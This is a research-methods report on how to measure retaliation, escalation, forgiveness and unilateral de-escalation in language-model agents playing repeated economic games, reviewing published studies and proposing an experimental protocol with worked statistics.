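GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude strongly favoured de-escalation and hardly escalated. People used escalation and de-escalation more evenly. The models returned cooperative moves more consistently than people did, but overall they returned competitive moves less often.

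Escalation here means attacking someone who was not attacking, which this report has so far called unprovoked harm. De-escalation requires only the first of the two conditions above, so the reply must be milder than the partner's last turn but need not be milder than the speaker's own. A speaker who is never competitive therefore scores 0 on escalation and 1 on de-escalation without ever becoming less competitive. Claude's results are close to this pattern, so they may show a calm manner rather than a readiness to end quarrels.

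The non-competitive category is also very broad. It includes both "I am sorry" and a seller's flat statement that the product did not come from their website, which an angry buyer could easily take as an insult. GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with the human-checked labels 81% of the time. The models were instructed to offer a compromise whenever they rejected an offer, which may explain part of the gap between them and people. All the models had the same instructions, so this can't explain the differences between models.

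Being the seller affected escalation more than personality did. After allowing for both speakers' personalities, the escalation ratio was 16.5 percentage points higher for human sellers than for human buyers. The gap was 22.4 points for GPT-4o mini, 13.7 for Claude and 6.6 for Gemini. No personality trait had a detectable effect on escalation or de-escalation in people.

When agents bargain with numbers, the analyst can see a concession directly. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B bargain over road space, one representing autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven vehicles. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road, and they reached an agreement as soon as their claims added up to 1 or less. Zhou and colleagues counted a game as escalating if, at least once,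 an agent raised its claim immediately after the other had pressed it to give way or dismissed its position.

Escalation occurred in all 330 games that broke down and in only 20 of the 750 that ended in agreement, or 2.7%. This difference doesn't show that escalation causes breakdown, because most of the agreements were reached in the first round, when there is no earlier claim to raise. The agents took 4,958 turns, two per round. Breakdowns always lasted five rounds, so they account for 3,300 turns, which leaves 1,658 turns, or 829 rounds, for the 750 agreements. Each agreement took at least one round, so at most 79 of them went beyond the first. Escalation therefore occurred in at least 25% of the agreements in which it was possible.

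Game length also affects the remaining comparison. Suppose each turn after the first round had the same 25% chance of escalation in every game. A breakdown has eight such turns, so 90% of breakdowns would include at least one escalation. An agreement reached in the second round has only two, so 44% of those agreements would include at least one. Zhou and colleagues warn that the difference in length may affect their figures.

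The agents' instructions are another possible cause of both escalation and breakdown, since an aggressive goal can make an agent raise its claim and also refuse to settle. When both agents had aggressive goals, about 31% of games ended in agreement, compared with nearly all games when both had fair ones. A higher claim also moves the total further from 1, so the escalation measure partly reflects the failure to agree. A causal test would have to force one agent to raise its claim in some games and not in others.

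One of the breakdowns contains a long series of unilateral cuts. The agent for autonomous vehicles lowered its claim by 0.05 in every round, from 0.85 to 0.65. The other raised its claim by 0.05 each time, from 0.30 to 0.50, so the total stayed at 1.15. The first agent's cuts were answered zero times out of four, and it persisted every time it could. (The two conditions don't work here, because the first agent's claim was always the larger one. Its later cuts count as unilateral because the other had just raised its claim.)

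The second agent's refusal left it with 22% of the road, because the rules divided the road in proportion to traffic when bargaining failed. It could have had 35% by accepting what was left in the last round. In its private notes, it called one of the first agent's cuts "a stalling tactic". The first agent had not made its intentions clear, since it said in the message with its first cut that its claim was still 0.80. Osgood's advice to announce concessions is meant to prevent this misunderstanding, though a single game can't show that an announcement would have helped.

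### Apologies and payments

An agent gives up less by apologising than by making a concession. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation follows an apology by presenting four language models with a round of the prisoner's dilemma that had supposedly just ended. Each model played against a copy of itself. Both copies decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if they did, and gave a reason for their decision. They then saw each other's answers and chose their next move. In some trials, the models also read about one earlier round and who had apologised after it.

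GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent. Without information about an earlier round, it apologised after 17 of 30 defections against a cooperator and after 6 of 30 rounds in which it was exploited. Mistral Large 3 apologised in all 30 cases of each kind, so its apologies did not indicate which side had defected.

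The next table shows how often each side cooperated after an apology, with and without the earlier round combined.

| Model | After defecting alone: apologiser | After defecting alone: other | After mutual defection: apologiser | After mutual defection: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
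| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

Only the columns for mutual defection measure unilateral de-escalation. An agent that defected alone had a cooperative partner, so its return to cooperation makes amends for its own attack. Gemini almost always cooperated after defecting alone, but the copy it had exploited cooperated less than half the time. If a study recorded only whether both sides cooperated, Gemini would look unreliable at making amends, even though mutual cooperation usually failed because the exploited copy defected.

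After mutual defection, Claude cooperated in 79% of cases if it had apologised and in 51% if it had not. Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it had not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised too regularly to allow this comparison. The figures for Claude and Mistral do not establish the effect of apologising, because the models chose when to apologise, and whatever led them to do so may also have affected their next move.

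In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. After defecting alone, a model had no penalty points and the other player had 10, so a transfer of 5 would leave them equal. The table covers the 30 trials per model that followed such a defection. The last three columns include only trials in which the model took over points.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Other cooperated | Both cooperated |
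|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini provides the best evidence that payment helps. It cooperated after all 30 of its apologies. The other copy cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one. That gap is far too large to be chance, although Gemini chose when to pay. Claude's results show the opposite pattern, with both copies cooperating in 3 of 14 trials with a payment and 9 of 16 without. Mistral paid every time, and its partner almost never responded.

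Some messages suggest that the models confused the two moves, which the prompts called Option A and Option B. After being exploited, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials, paid nothing, and urged both sides to cooperate by choosing Option A, the harmful one. It then chose A every time, while its partner cooperated in 21 of the trials. Claude also sometimes proposed that both sides choose A to reduce their penalties. A model that has misread the options can break its promise without intending to deceive, so an experimenter should first check that it can identify which option is harmful.

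A verbal apology carries no penalty, so an agent that plans to defect again can offer one as easily as an agent that wants peace. A payment does not necessarily distinguish them either. In the standard version of the game, each side had a penalty of 6 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, and an agent that defected alone had none. Suppose both sides will keep defecting unless the apology works. An honest agent then saves 4 points a round, while a cheat saves 6 in the next round and nothing after that, because the other side stops trusting it. If only one round remains, the cheat gains more from the apology, so it could make a larger payment than the honest agent. Over two rounds, the honest agent saves 8 and the cheat still saves only 6, so only the honest agent would benefit from making a payment between 6 and 8. The average payments of 3.5 to 5.0 were too small to rule out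 a cheat.

An agent that cooperates after mutual defection risks a penalty of 10 instead of 6 if the other side defects again, and it takes the same risk each time it persists. Ufeoshi and colleagues recorded only one move after each apology, which is enough to estimate initiation but not persistence. In the punishment game, a cut saves the fee, and the only risk is that it may encourage the opponent to attack again.

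## Designing an experiment that can identify these quantities

An experiment can find no retaliation only because the agents had no way to retaliate. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play the public goods game in groups of four, with a punishment stage. For each size, Teo correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The six correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.12, which Teo took as a sign that the models did not retaliate.

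The prompts that Teo prints explain the result at least as well. An agent deciding whom to punish saw what each player had contributed in the current round, but not how many points it had itself received in the previous round, or from whom. The prompt also told it that its targets "will not know who punished them". Since no model could tell whether it had been punished, the correlations would have been close to zero however vindictive the models were.

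The program also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number in a model's answer. False zeros weaken a correlation, contrary to Teo's argument that they hardly affect the correlations because these are relative measures. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 4 points equally often and always returns what it received. If the program records a random 30% of its answers as zeros, the slope falls from 1 to 0.7 and the correlation from 1 to 0.73.

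Some of Teo's evidence avoids both problems. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already punished high contributors in round 1, which can't be revenge because nobody had been punished yet. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in round 1 but high contributors more over the whole game, so its first round does not explain its later behaviour.

### Forced provocations

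Forcing a harmful act at a random moment avoids the false signs of retaliation described in "How strongly retaliation responds to punishment received". Responsiveness is then the average move after a forced act minus the average move at the same point in games without one. Random timing also separates the effect of the provocation from the effect of the round number.

Varying the size of the provocation gives a slope. Its standard error is

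$$SE(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical scatter of the replies around the line and the $r_i$ are the forced sizes. Suppose replies scatter by 2 points and the experimenter can afford 60 games. Forcing 0 points in half of them and 8 in the other half gives a standard error of 2/√960, or 0.065. Spreading the games evenly over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points gives 2/√480, or 0.091. The two-size design is more precise, but it can't distinguish an agent whose replies rise steadily from one that ignores anything up to 4 points and hits back hard above that.

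Yao and colleagues forced a defection in their quantity-setting game between language models. Both firms had been producing the cooperative quantity, 3.75. In round 6 the researchers raised one firm's output to 5.625, and the agent running the other firm produced 5.0. In round 7 they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. The researchers describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness.

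Most of the retaliation could be ordinary self-interest. With their payoffs, a firm whose rival produces $y$ earns the most by producing $(15-y)/2$, which is 4.69 when the rival produces 5.625. A purely selfish agent would therefore have covered 0.94 of the 1.25 by which this agent raised its output. The remaining 0.31 cost the agent 0.1 in profit and its rival 1.8. The return to 3.75 is harder to explain by self-interest. Against a rival producing 2.5, the most profitable quantity was 6.25, so the agent gave up a profit of 39.1 for one of 32.8. (These figures assume, as the researchers' equations do, that the agent was responding to the rival's output in the same round.)

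This one run shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it does. A model that retaliates in only one game out of twenty could also produce such a run. The test used only one size of provocation, so it can't give the slope of retaliation against provocation size. The forced concession came just one round after the forced defection, so the run doesn't show how long the agent would have kept punishing, or whether it would have stopped without the concession.

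Instructions can also produce the behaviour an experimenter wants to measure. In the same paper, the prompt for a bidding game instructs the agent to punish an opponent that exploits it, so an agent that retaliates may only be following the instruction.

### Names, amounts and several chances to reply

In a group, a player may punish someone for contributing little or for having punished them earlier. *Cooperation Norms in Multiple-Stage Punishment* (Nicklisch and Wolff, 2011) separated the two motives in an experiment with 144 people. Players in groups of four contributed to a common pot, could then pay 1 unit to announce that they would punish someone, and finally chose how many points to assign, from 0 to 10. Punishment stages continued as long as anyone made an announcement. Players saw who had punished whom, but they got new groups and new identity numbers every round, so they could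 only take revenge within the same round. *SODE* also hid partners' identities between matches.

Nicklisch and Wolff could therefore estimate the effect of a target's contribution and the effect of the points that target had just assigned. In the second stage, each point a player received from someone raised the player's chance of announcing a punishment against that person by 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This is a large effect, because players made only about 4% of possible announcements.

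The researchers recorded the decision to punish separately from the number of points, and found that the two can move in opposite directions. In the third stage, each point received still raised the chance of an announcement by about 1 percentage point, but players who had received more points assigned fewer. The researchers tentatively suggest that these players were saving what was left of their earnings. But when bystanders could approve or disapprove of each announcement, players who had received more points did not assign fewer, although they had the same reason to save. There is also little data from the third stage, because the average round had fewer than two punishment stages.

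Extra stages make feuds possible but not common, so an experimenter who waits for agents to start them will collect few. Forcing a provocation gives every pair a conflict to continue or end.

The agents also need enough money to continue, for the reasons given in "When a feud ends". The experimenter can give them a new allowance every turn that covers the maximum number of points. If agents keep whatever they don't spend, punishing still costs them money.

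Changing that price tests whether an agent de-escalates only to save the fee. Giving the two agents different fee-to-fine ratios shows whether an agent matches what the other spent or what it lost itself. Suppose that for each point assigned, A pays 1 unit to take 3 from B, while B pays 1 unit to take 6 from A. If A assigns 4 points, A spends 4 units and B loses 12. B would then need to assign 4 points to match A's spending, but only 2 to match its own loss.

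### Opponents that follow a script

An experimenter who uses a scripted opponent must decide whether to reveal its rule. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told 100 students that they would play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot using grim trigger. Revealing the rule removed any doubt about what the opponent would do next, and few people feel generous towards a robot. What remained was a calculation. A student earned 75 points in each round of mutual cooperation. The first defection earned 120 and every later round of mutual defection 30. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, cooperating throughout is better when

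$$\frac{75}{1-\delta} > 120 + \frac{30\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is above 0.5. The six values in the experiment ran from 0.1 to 0.7, and cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5% at the lowest to 76% at the highest.

A student who had defected could gain nothing by cooperating again, because the robot would defect for the rest of the game. Yet 52% did so at least once. They made 182 such moves, or 7.6% of all choices after the first round. That share understates the rate among students who had already defected, because most of those choices either came before any defection or were themselves defections. The average number of defections per student implies that the rate was at least 13.7%. Some students may have been testing the robot, and others may have pressed the wrong button.

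In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating after mutual defection counts as unilateral de-escalation. To measure how often an agent does this when doing so can't restore cooperation, an experimenter can have it play an opponent known to use grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. The experimenter can then subtract that rate from the agent's rate against other opponents. Tit-for-tat is unsuitable for this baseline because cooperating with it after a defection can restore cooperation. Duffy and colleagues rejected tit-for-tat as their script partly for that reason.

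When the experimenter doesn't reveal the opponent's rule, an agent can look unforgiving because it has misjudged its opponent. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games against five undisclosed scripts. The model saw only the last ten rounds. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked which kind of opponent it was facing. Tit-for-tat and a script that always defects produce identical records once both sides have defected for long enough. As mutual defections filled the ten visible rounds, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for the script that always defects, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

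If the experimenter tells the agent the opponent's rule in half the games, the difference in behaviour between the halves shows how much of that behaviour comes from misjudging the opponent. When the rule is hidden, a tit-for-tat script could occasionally cooperate at random to give the agent a chance to recognise tit-for-tat.

Scripts can't replace free play entirely, because in a real feud each side reacts to the other. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how rewriting a model's persona affects cooperation in both settings. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, replacing a plain description with a more elaborate one cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Against four scripts, the same change moved cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect was also larger in free play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but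 smaller for DeepSeek V3.2.

Feedback between the agents may explain only part of the difference. In free play both agents received the new description, while in games against a script only one player did. Three of the four scripts also ignored the agent's moves. A fairer comparison would include free-play games in which only one agent gets the new description.

### Asking for every reply in advance

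In the strategy method, the experimenter describes each possible provocation and asks the agent how it would reply. This covers provocations that rarely happen in play and shows how a single agent's reply varies across the full range of provocations. With language models, the experimenter can ask each question in a fresh session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Teo applied the method to contributions by telling a model how much the other three players would each put in the pot. The stated amount ran from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, and Teo repeated each amount twenty times. Across five temperature settings (discussed below), the slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion model. But in live games, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas people's contributions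 fall. Teo concludes that the models can respond to others but do not adjust as a game unfolds.

Contributions can stay flat or rise even when agents respond to one another. Suppose each agent contributes 6 tokens plus 0.57 times the others' average contribution. Contributions then settle at 6/(1 − 0.57), or about 14, and a group that starts at 10 will rise towards 14 because its members respond to one another. The slope of 0.57 is Teo's for the 32-billion-parameter model at one temperature, and the 6 is invented. To test whether stated replies carry over to play, an experimenter should force the same provocations in live games and compare the response curve from play with the stated one.

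The strategy method works for the first reply, so it can measure responsiveness, the retaliation ratio and leniency. It is much less useful for feuds, because the number of possible histories doubles with every yes-or-no move and grows elevenfold with every move that has eleven levels of harm.

### How the game ends

A known last round can produce harm that looks like escalation. In the quantity game of Yao and colleagues, an agent raised its output from 3.75 to 4.5 in round 9 although its rival was still cooperating, and output reached 5.25 in the tenth and last round. Some models don't react to the end. Teo's 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at four of five temperatures when the prompt announced the final round. The described length of the game still affected its contributions, which were 1.8 to 3.3 tokens higher when it was told that each round had an 80% chance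 of being followed by another than when it was told that there would be ten rounds.

If the game ends at random, players cannot know which round will be the last, but they may still guess. Duffy and colleagues found that cooperation fell as a game went on, although the chance of another round stayed the same. They suspect that some students were "sniping", which means trying to defect in the final round before the robot could respond.

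Random endings also cut off many reconciliations. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of games last ten more rounds after a provocation. It is better to announce a minimum length and end the game at random only after that. If a game lasts at least 30 rounds and the forced provocation comes by round 10, every pair has at least 20 rounds to reconcile, and the agents still don't know which round will be the last.

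### Problems particular to language models

The names of the options and the wording of the prompt can determine what a model does. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the prompt did not ask for reasoning first, Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen models cooperated in every round of every run. With neutral labels, they no longer did. A study that used only the loaded labels would have no defections to use in measuring leniency or forgiveness. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had an even larger effect on the Llama model, which then defected almost every time.

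Even neutral labels can bias a model's choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a preference for the option called A that persisted when the order was reversed, so it came from the letter, not the position. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always used A and B in the same order and acknowledges that the effect on its results is unknown. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* drew one of six letter pairs, such as J and F, for each game and reshuffled the options every round, so the letter for cooperation could change between rounds. This averages out any preference for a letter, but it also means that a model that copies its opponent's last letter will sometimes do the opposite of what its opponent did. For measuring retaliation, it is safer to randomise the labels between games and keep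 them fixed within each game.

In games with points, the name of the punishment can also affect contributions. Teo tried four names for the same deduction. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the deduction was called "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points". The names that led to higher contributions differed between models, so no single wording is a neutral standard.

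**Visible history.** An agent that sees only the last ten rounds can't respond to an earlier provocation, unless its own later moves still reflect it. Apparent forgiveness may therefore occur only because the provocation has dropped out of the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds for seven open-weight models in four games. It reports that a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds, 36.2% when it saw five and 20.6% when it saw 80. Five of the other six models almost always cooperated in that game when they saw at least one round.

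A longer history contains both more text and more past defections. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues showed models 80 rounds of history in a trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. They also paired models that saw 80 rounds with copies that saw two, and the copy with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

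Cooperation rates can't show whether a longer history made the models less lenient, less forgiving or more likely to defect unprovoked. An experimenter can find out by forcing the same provocation under different history lengths. If the time to peace grows in step with the number of visible rounds, the agents are probably forgetting the provocation.

**Temperature** controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. At 0 the model nearly always takes the most likely option, so a model with a 60% chance of retaliating would retaliate almost every time, and its leniency would appear to be close to 0 instead of 40%. Answers can still vary at a temperature of 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) attributes this variation to rounding in the hardware, changes in the provider's systems and unannounced model updates. If a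 high temperature makes 20% of moves random, the difference in attack rates shrinks by a fifth, so an agent that always retaliates scores 0.8 instead of 1.

**Repeated runs.** A hundred games played by one model are not a hundred participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that separate answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but treating them as different participants makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Moves within a game are more closely related still. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

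$$DEFF = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of observations in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If 30 games supply 20 replies each and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 600 replies carry about as much information as 125 independent ones.

What counts as one independent observation depends on the claim. To describe one model under one prompt, the experimenter should count games, as Ye and colleagues did with 30 runs per condition. A claim about the model under any reasonable wording requires testing many wordings, and a claim about reasoning models in general requires testing many models. *GYROval* reports that with panels of only 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5% false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Liu and colleagues collected more than 378,000 pieces of written reasoning, but their cooperation rates are based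 on three runs per setting.

### What each quantity needs

| Quantity | Minimum design | Typical confound |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Forced acts of random size at random times, with some of size zero | Habit, or an outside event that makes both agents aggressive |
| Retaliation ratio | Graded harm with a fixed loss per point | Harm the agent would have done anyway; a maximum that caps replies |
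| Escalation | Several turns of free play after a small provocation | A known last round |
| Stopping hazard | Repeated chances to reply, with a new allowance each time | Lack of money; a mixture of quick and slow pairs |
| Leniency | One forced act after a peaceful start | The agent takes the act for an accident |
| Forgiveness | An opponent that stops attacking after the agent retaliates | The provocation drops out of the visible history |
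| Time to reconciliation | A friendly act, a matched control and a long game | Friendly contact that would have happened anyway |
| Unilateral de-escalation | An opponent that keeps attacking whatever the agent does | Saving the fee; random moves |

### A protocol that measures all of them

The following experiment extends the punishment game from the twelve-turn record. It needs only one model, which plays against copies of itself and against scripted opponents.

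1. **Set the rules.** Two agents take turns. On each turn an agent receives 20 units and may harm the other, give it a gift or do nothing. Harm and gifts both run from 1 to 10 points. A point of harm takes 3 units from the other agent and a point of gift adds 3. Each point of gift costs the giver 1 unit, while the price of a point of harm is 0, 1 or 2 units, drawn at random for each game. Agents keep what they don't spend, and losses come out of a separate score that may fall below zero. The prompt promises at least 30 turns, then a 90% chance of each further turn. It shows the full history, including who did what, and gives no advice about strategy.

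2. **Check understanding.** Ask the model what each option costs and whom it harms. Use several sets of labels and wordings, and replace any that it misreads.

3. **Play 50 openings.** Let two copies of the model play freely until a random turn between 5 and 10, then save the game. Draw a new set of labels for each opening.

4. **Copy and provoke.** Continue each opening in five copies. In three of them, force one agent to assign 2, 5 or 8 points. In the other two, force it to do nothing, which gives a matched control and a measure of chance variation between controls. Record the forced move in both agents' histories like any other. A model that knows its past only from the prompt can't tell that the program made the move.

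5. **Let both agents play on.** The first reply gives responsiveness and the retaliation ratio, and also leniency if the opening was peaceful. Later turns give escalation, the stopping hazard and the time to the first gift.

6. **Add three scripts.** From the same openings, play the agent against a script that attacks once with 5 points and then does nothing, which tests forgiveness. A second script assigns 4 points on each of eight turns whatever the agent does, which shows whether the agent makes unilateral cuts and persists with them. A third script attacks once with 5 points, copies the agent's harm for a random number of turns and then stops for good, which shows whether the agent answers a cut. Reveal the rule in half of these games.

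7. **Ask for replies in advance.** In fresh sessions, show the model each saved opening and ask how it would respond to every amount of harm from 0 to 10. Compare the answers with its live replies to the forced amounts.

8. **Handle missing data.** If the program can't read an answer, ask once more and then record it as missing. Treat any event that has not happened by the end of a game as censored.

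9. **Repeat part of the experiment.** Use a second temperature and a history limited to ten turns. Choose the main comparisons beforehand, and set the number of openings with a calculation like the one in "Leniency and forgiveness".

Suppose a model's first replies do an average of 0.4 points of harm in one set of controls, and 1.6, 3.9 and 6.1 points after provocations of 2, 5 and 8. The least-squares line through these four averages has a slope of 26.5/36.75, or 0.72, and an intercept of 0.30. The plain retaliation ratios are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, which suggests that the model holds back slightly more as provocations get larger. But subtracting the 0.4 points of harm it would have done anyway gives ratios of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.71, so the part of the reply caused by the provocation grows slightly more than in proportion to the provocation.

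All five copies of an opening share the same past, so the 250 continuations are not independent. To calculate a 95% interval for the slope, the analyst can draw 50 openings at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the slope using all five copies of each opening drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the slopes.

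## Whether a score describes the agent, the pair or the game

Either side can end a feud by not replying, so a feud's length depends on both agents. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, except that A lets a defection pass with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$. B defects once by mistake, and nobody makes another mistake. A retaliates with probability $1-a$. If it does, B retaliates with probability $1-b$, and so on until one of them lets a defection pass. The expected number of retaliations is

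$$N = (1-a) + (1-a)(1-b) + (1-a)^2(1-b) + \cdots = \frac{(1-a)(2-b)}{1-(1-a)(1-b)}$$

The first two terms add up to $(1-a)(2-b)$, and each later pair of terms is the previous pair multiplied by $(1-a)(1-b)$.

| A, who replies first, lets pass | B lets pass | Expected retaliations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

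When both agents have the same chance $h$, the formula reduces to $(1-h)/h$, as in "When a feud ends". The mixed pairs are much closer to the generous pair than to the strict one, because one generous agent is enough to end most feuds. An agent that lets only 10% of defections pass averages nine retaliations with a copy of itself and fewer than three with a more generous partner, though its rule is the same in both cases.

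The cooperation rate has the same problem. Let $p$ be an agent's chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and $q$ its chance after its partner defected, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be the partner's. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give the agent's long-run cooperation rate as

$$c = \frac{q + (p-q)\,q'}{1-(p-q)(p'-q')}$$

An agent with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ cooperates 90% of the time with a partner that always cooperates, 50% with a copy of itself and 10% with a partner that always defects. Its responsiveness, $p - q$, is 0.8 in all three cases. Responsiveness therefore describes this agent better than its cooperation rate does, although a real agent may also change its rule to suit the partner.

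Whether agents keep or change partners can affect their ranking. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Phi earned less than Llama over 100 rounds with a fixed partner (177 points against 240) but more when partners changed (248 against 233). Each figure is one agent's total, so chance could explain the reversal.

### Playing every agent against every other

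To separate an agent's part from its partner's, an experimenter can have every agent play every other, which psychologists call a round robin. The harm that agent $i$ does to agent $j$ then splits into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = m + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how much more harm $i$ does than other agents, $\beta_j$ is how much more harm $j$ receives, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is what is specific to $i$'s treatment of $j$. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* uses the same equation for people's judgments of one another.

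The table below gives invented averages, in points of harm per turn, for four AI agents.

| Harm done by | To K | To L | To M | To N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| N | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

K directs 2 points more than the overall average of 3 at its opponents, and L receives 1 point more than average. Together, these effects predict 6 points from K to L. The actual figure is 7, so 1 point is particular to K's treatment of L. With only one game per pairing, that point could also be chance, so each pair has to play several times.

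If L had instead met only K, and M had met only N, L would have done 4 points of harm and M only 1, though their averages against all four agents are 3 and 2. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* describes the same problem on a playground, where a child's anger score partly reflects which other children they happened to meet. According to *ARRMA*, a round robin needs groups of at least four, and no analysis can separate the effects if each person meets only one partner.

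Testing a model only against copies of itself, as many of the experiments above did, gives only the diagonal of the table. K's figure there is 5 points higher than N's, but K's average over all partners is only 3 points higher. (People can't play against themselves, so for them the diagonal is empty and the simple averages need a correction.)

The full table also separates two kinds of reciprocity, which *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* distinguishes. In the first, agents that do more harm to everyone may also receive more from everyone, as K does. In the second, an agent that is unusually harsh to one opponent may get unusually harsh treatment back from that opponent. L does 4 points of harm to K, exactly the amount expected from their general tendencies, so L does not return K's unusual harshness toward L. A simple correlation between harm given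 and harm received would mix the two kinds of reciprocity.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2 and others played several two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against each other and against people.

With language models, each row should represent a model together with its prompt, because a score averaged over different prompts may not describe the model's behaviour under any of them. Ye and colleagues found that changing only the format of a persona changed the cooperation rate between two copies of a model by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Vietnamese prompts for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large,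 and found that models which did better in one language often did worse in the other.

### How the game changes the outcome

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as the harmful move, but the first attack ended the game. In the baseline, two copies of a model played for up to ten periods without knowing how many there would be. One variation added a third copy, another announced that there would be exactly ten periods, and another let the agents send public messages.

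The figures below are the percentages of games that ended in war. Each model played 20 games of each type, and its percentages are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
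| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the baseline, the war rate ranges from 0% to 95% depending on the model. When the end of the game is known, the choice of model makes no difference. Sonnet would therefore seem peaceful to a tester who used only the baseline, but as warlike as GPT-5 to one who used only the game with a known end.

Part of the increase with three agents is arithmetic, because a third agent is one more that might attack. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacks in the first period with probability 0.5, at least one of two will attack 75% of the time and at least one of three 87.5%. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 70.8%, so about a third of the increase from 65% to 81.3% needs no change in any agent's behaviour. (The calculation assumes that agents choose independently, which fits the baseline well. It predicts that both agents attacked in about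 26 games, and they did so in 27.)

Because the first attack ends the game, these figures measure first strikes. They can't show whether messages or a third agent would also change retaliation or the length of feuds.

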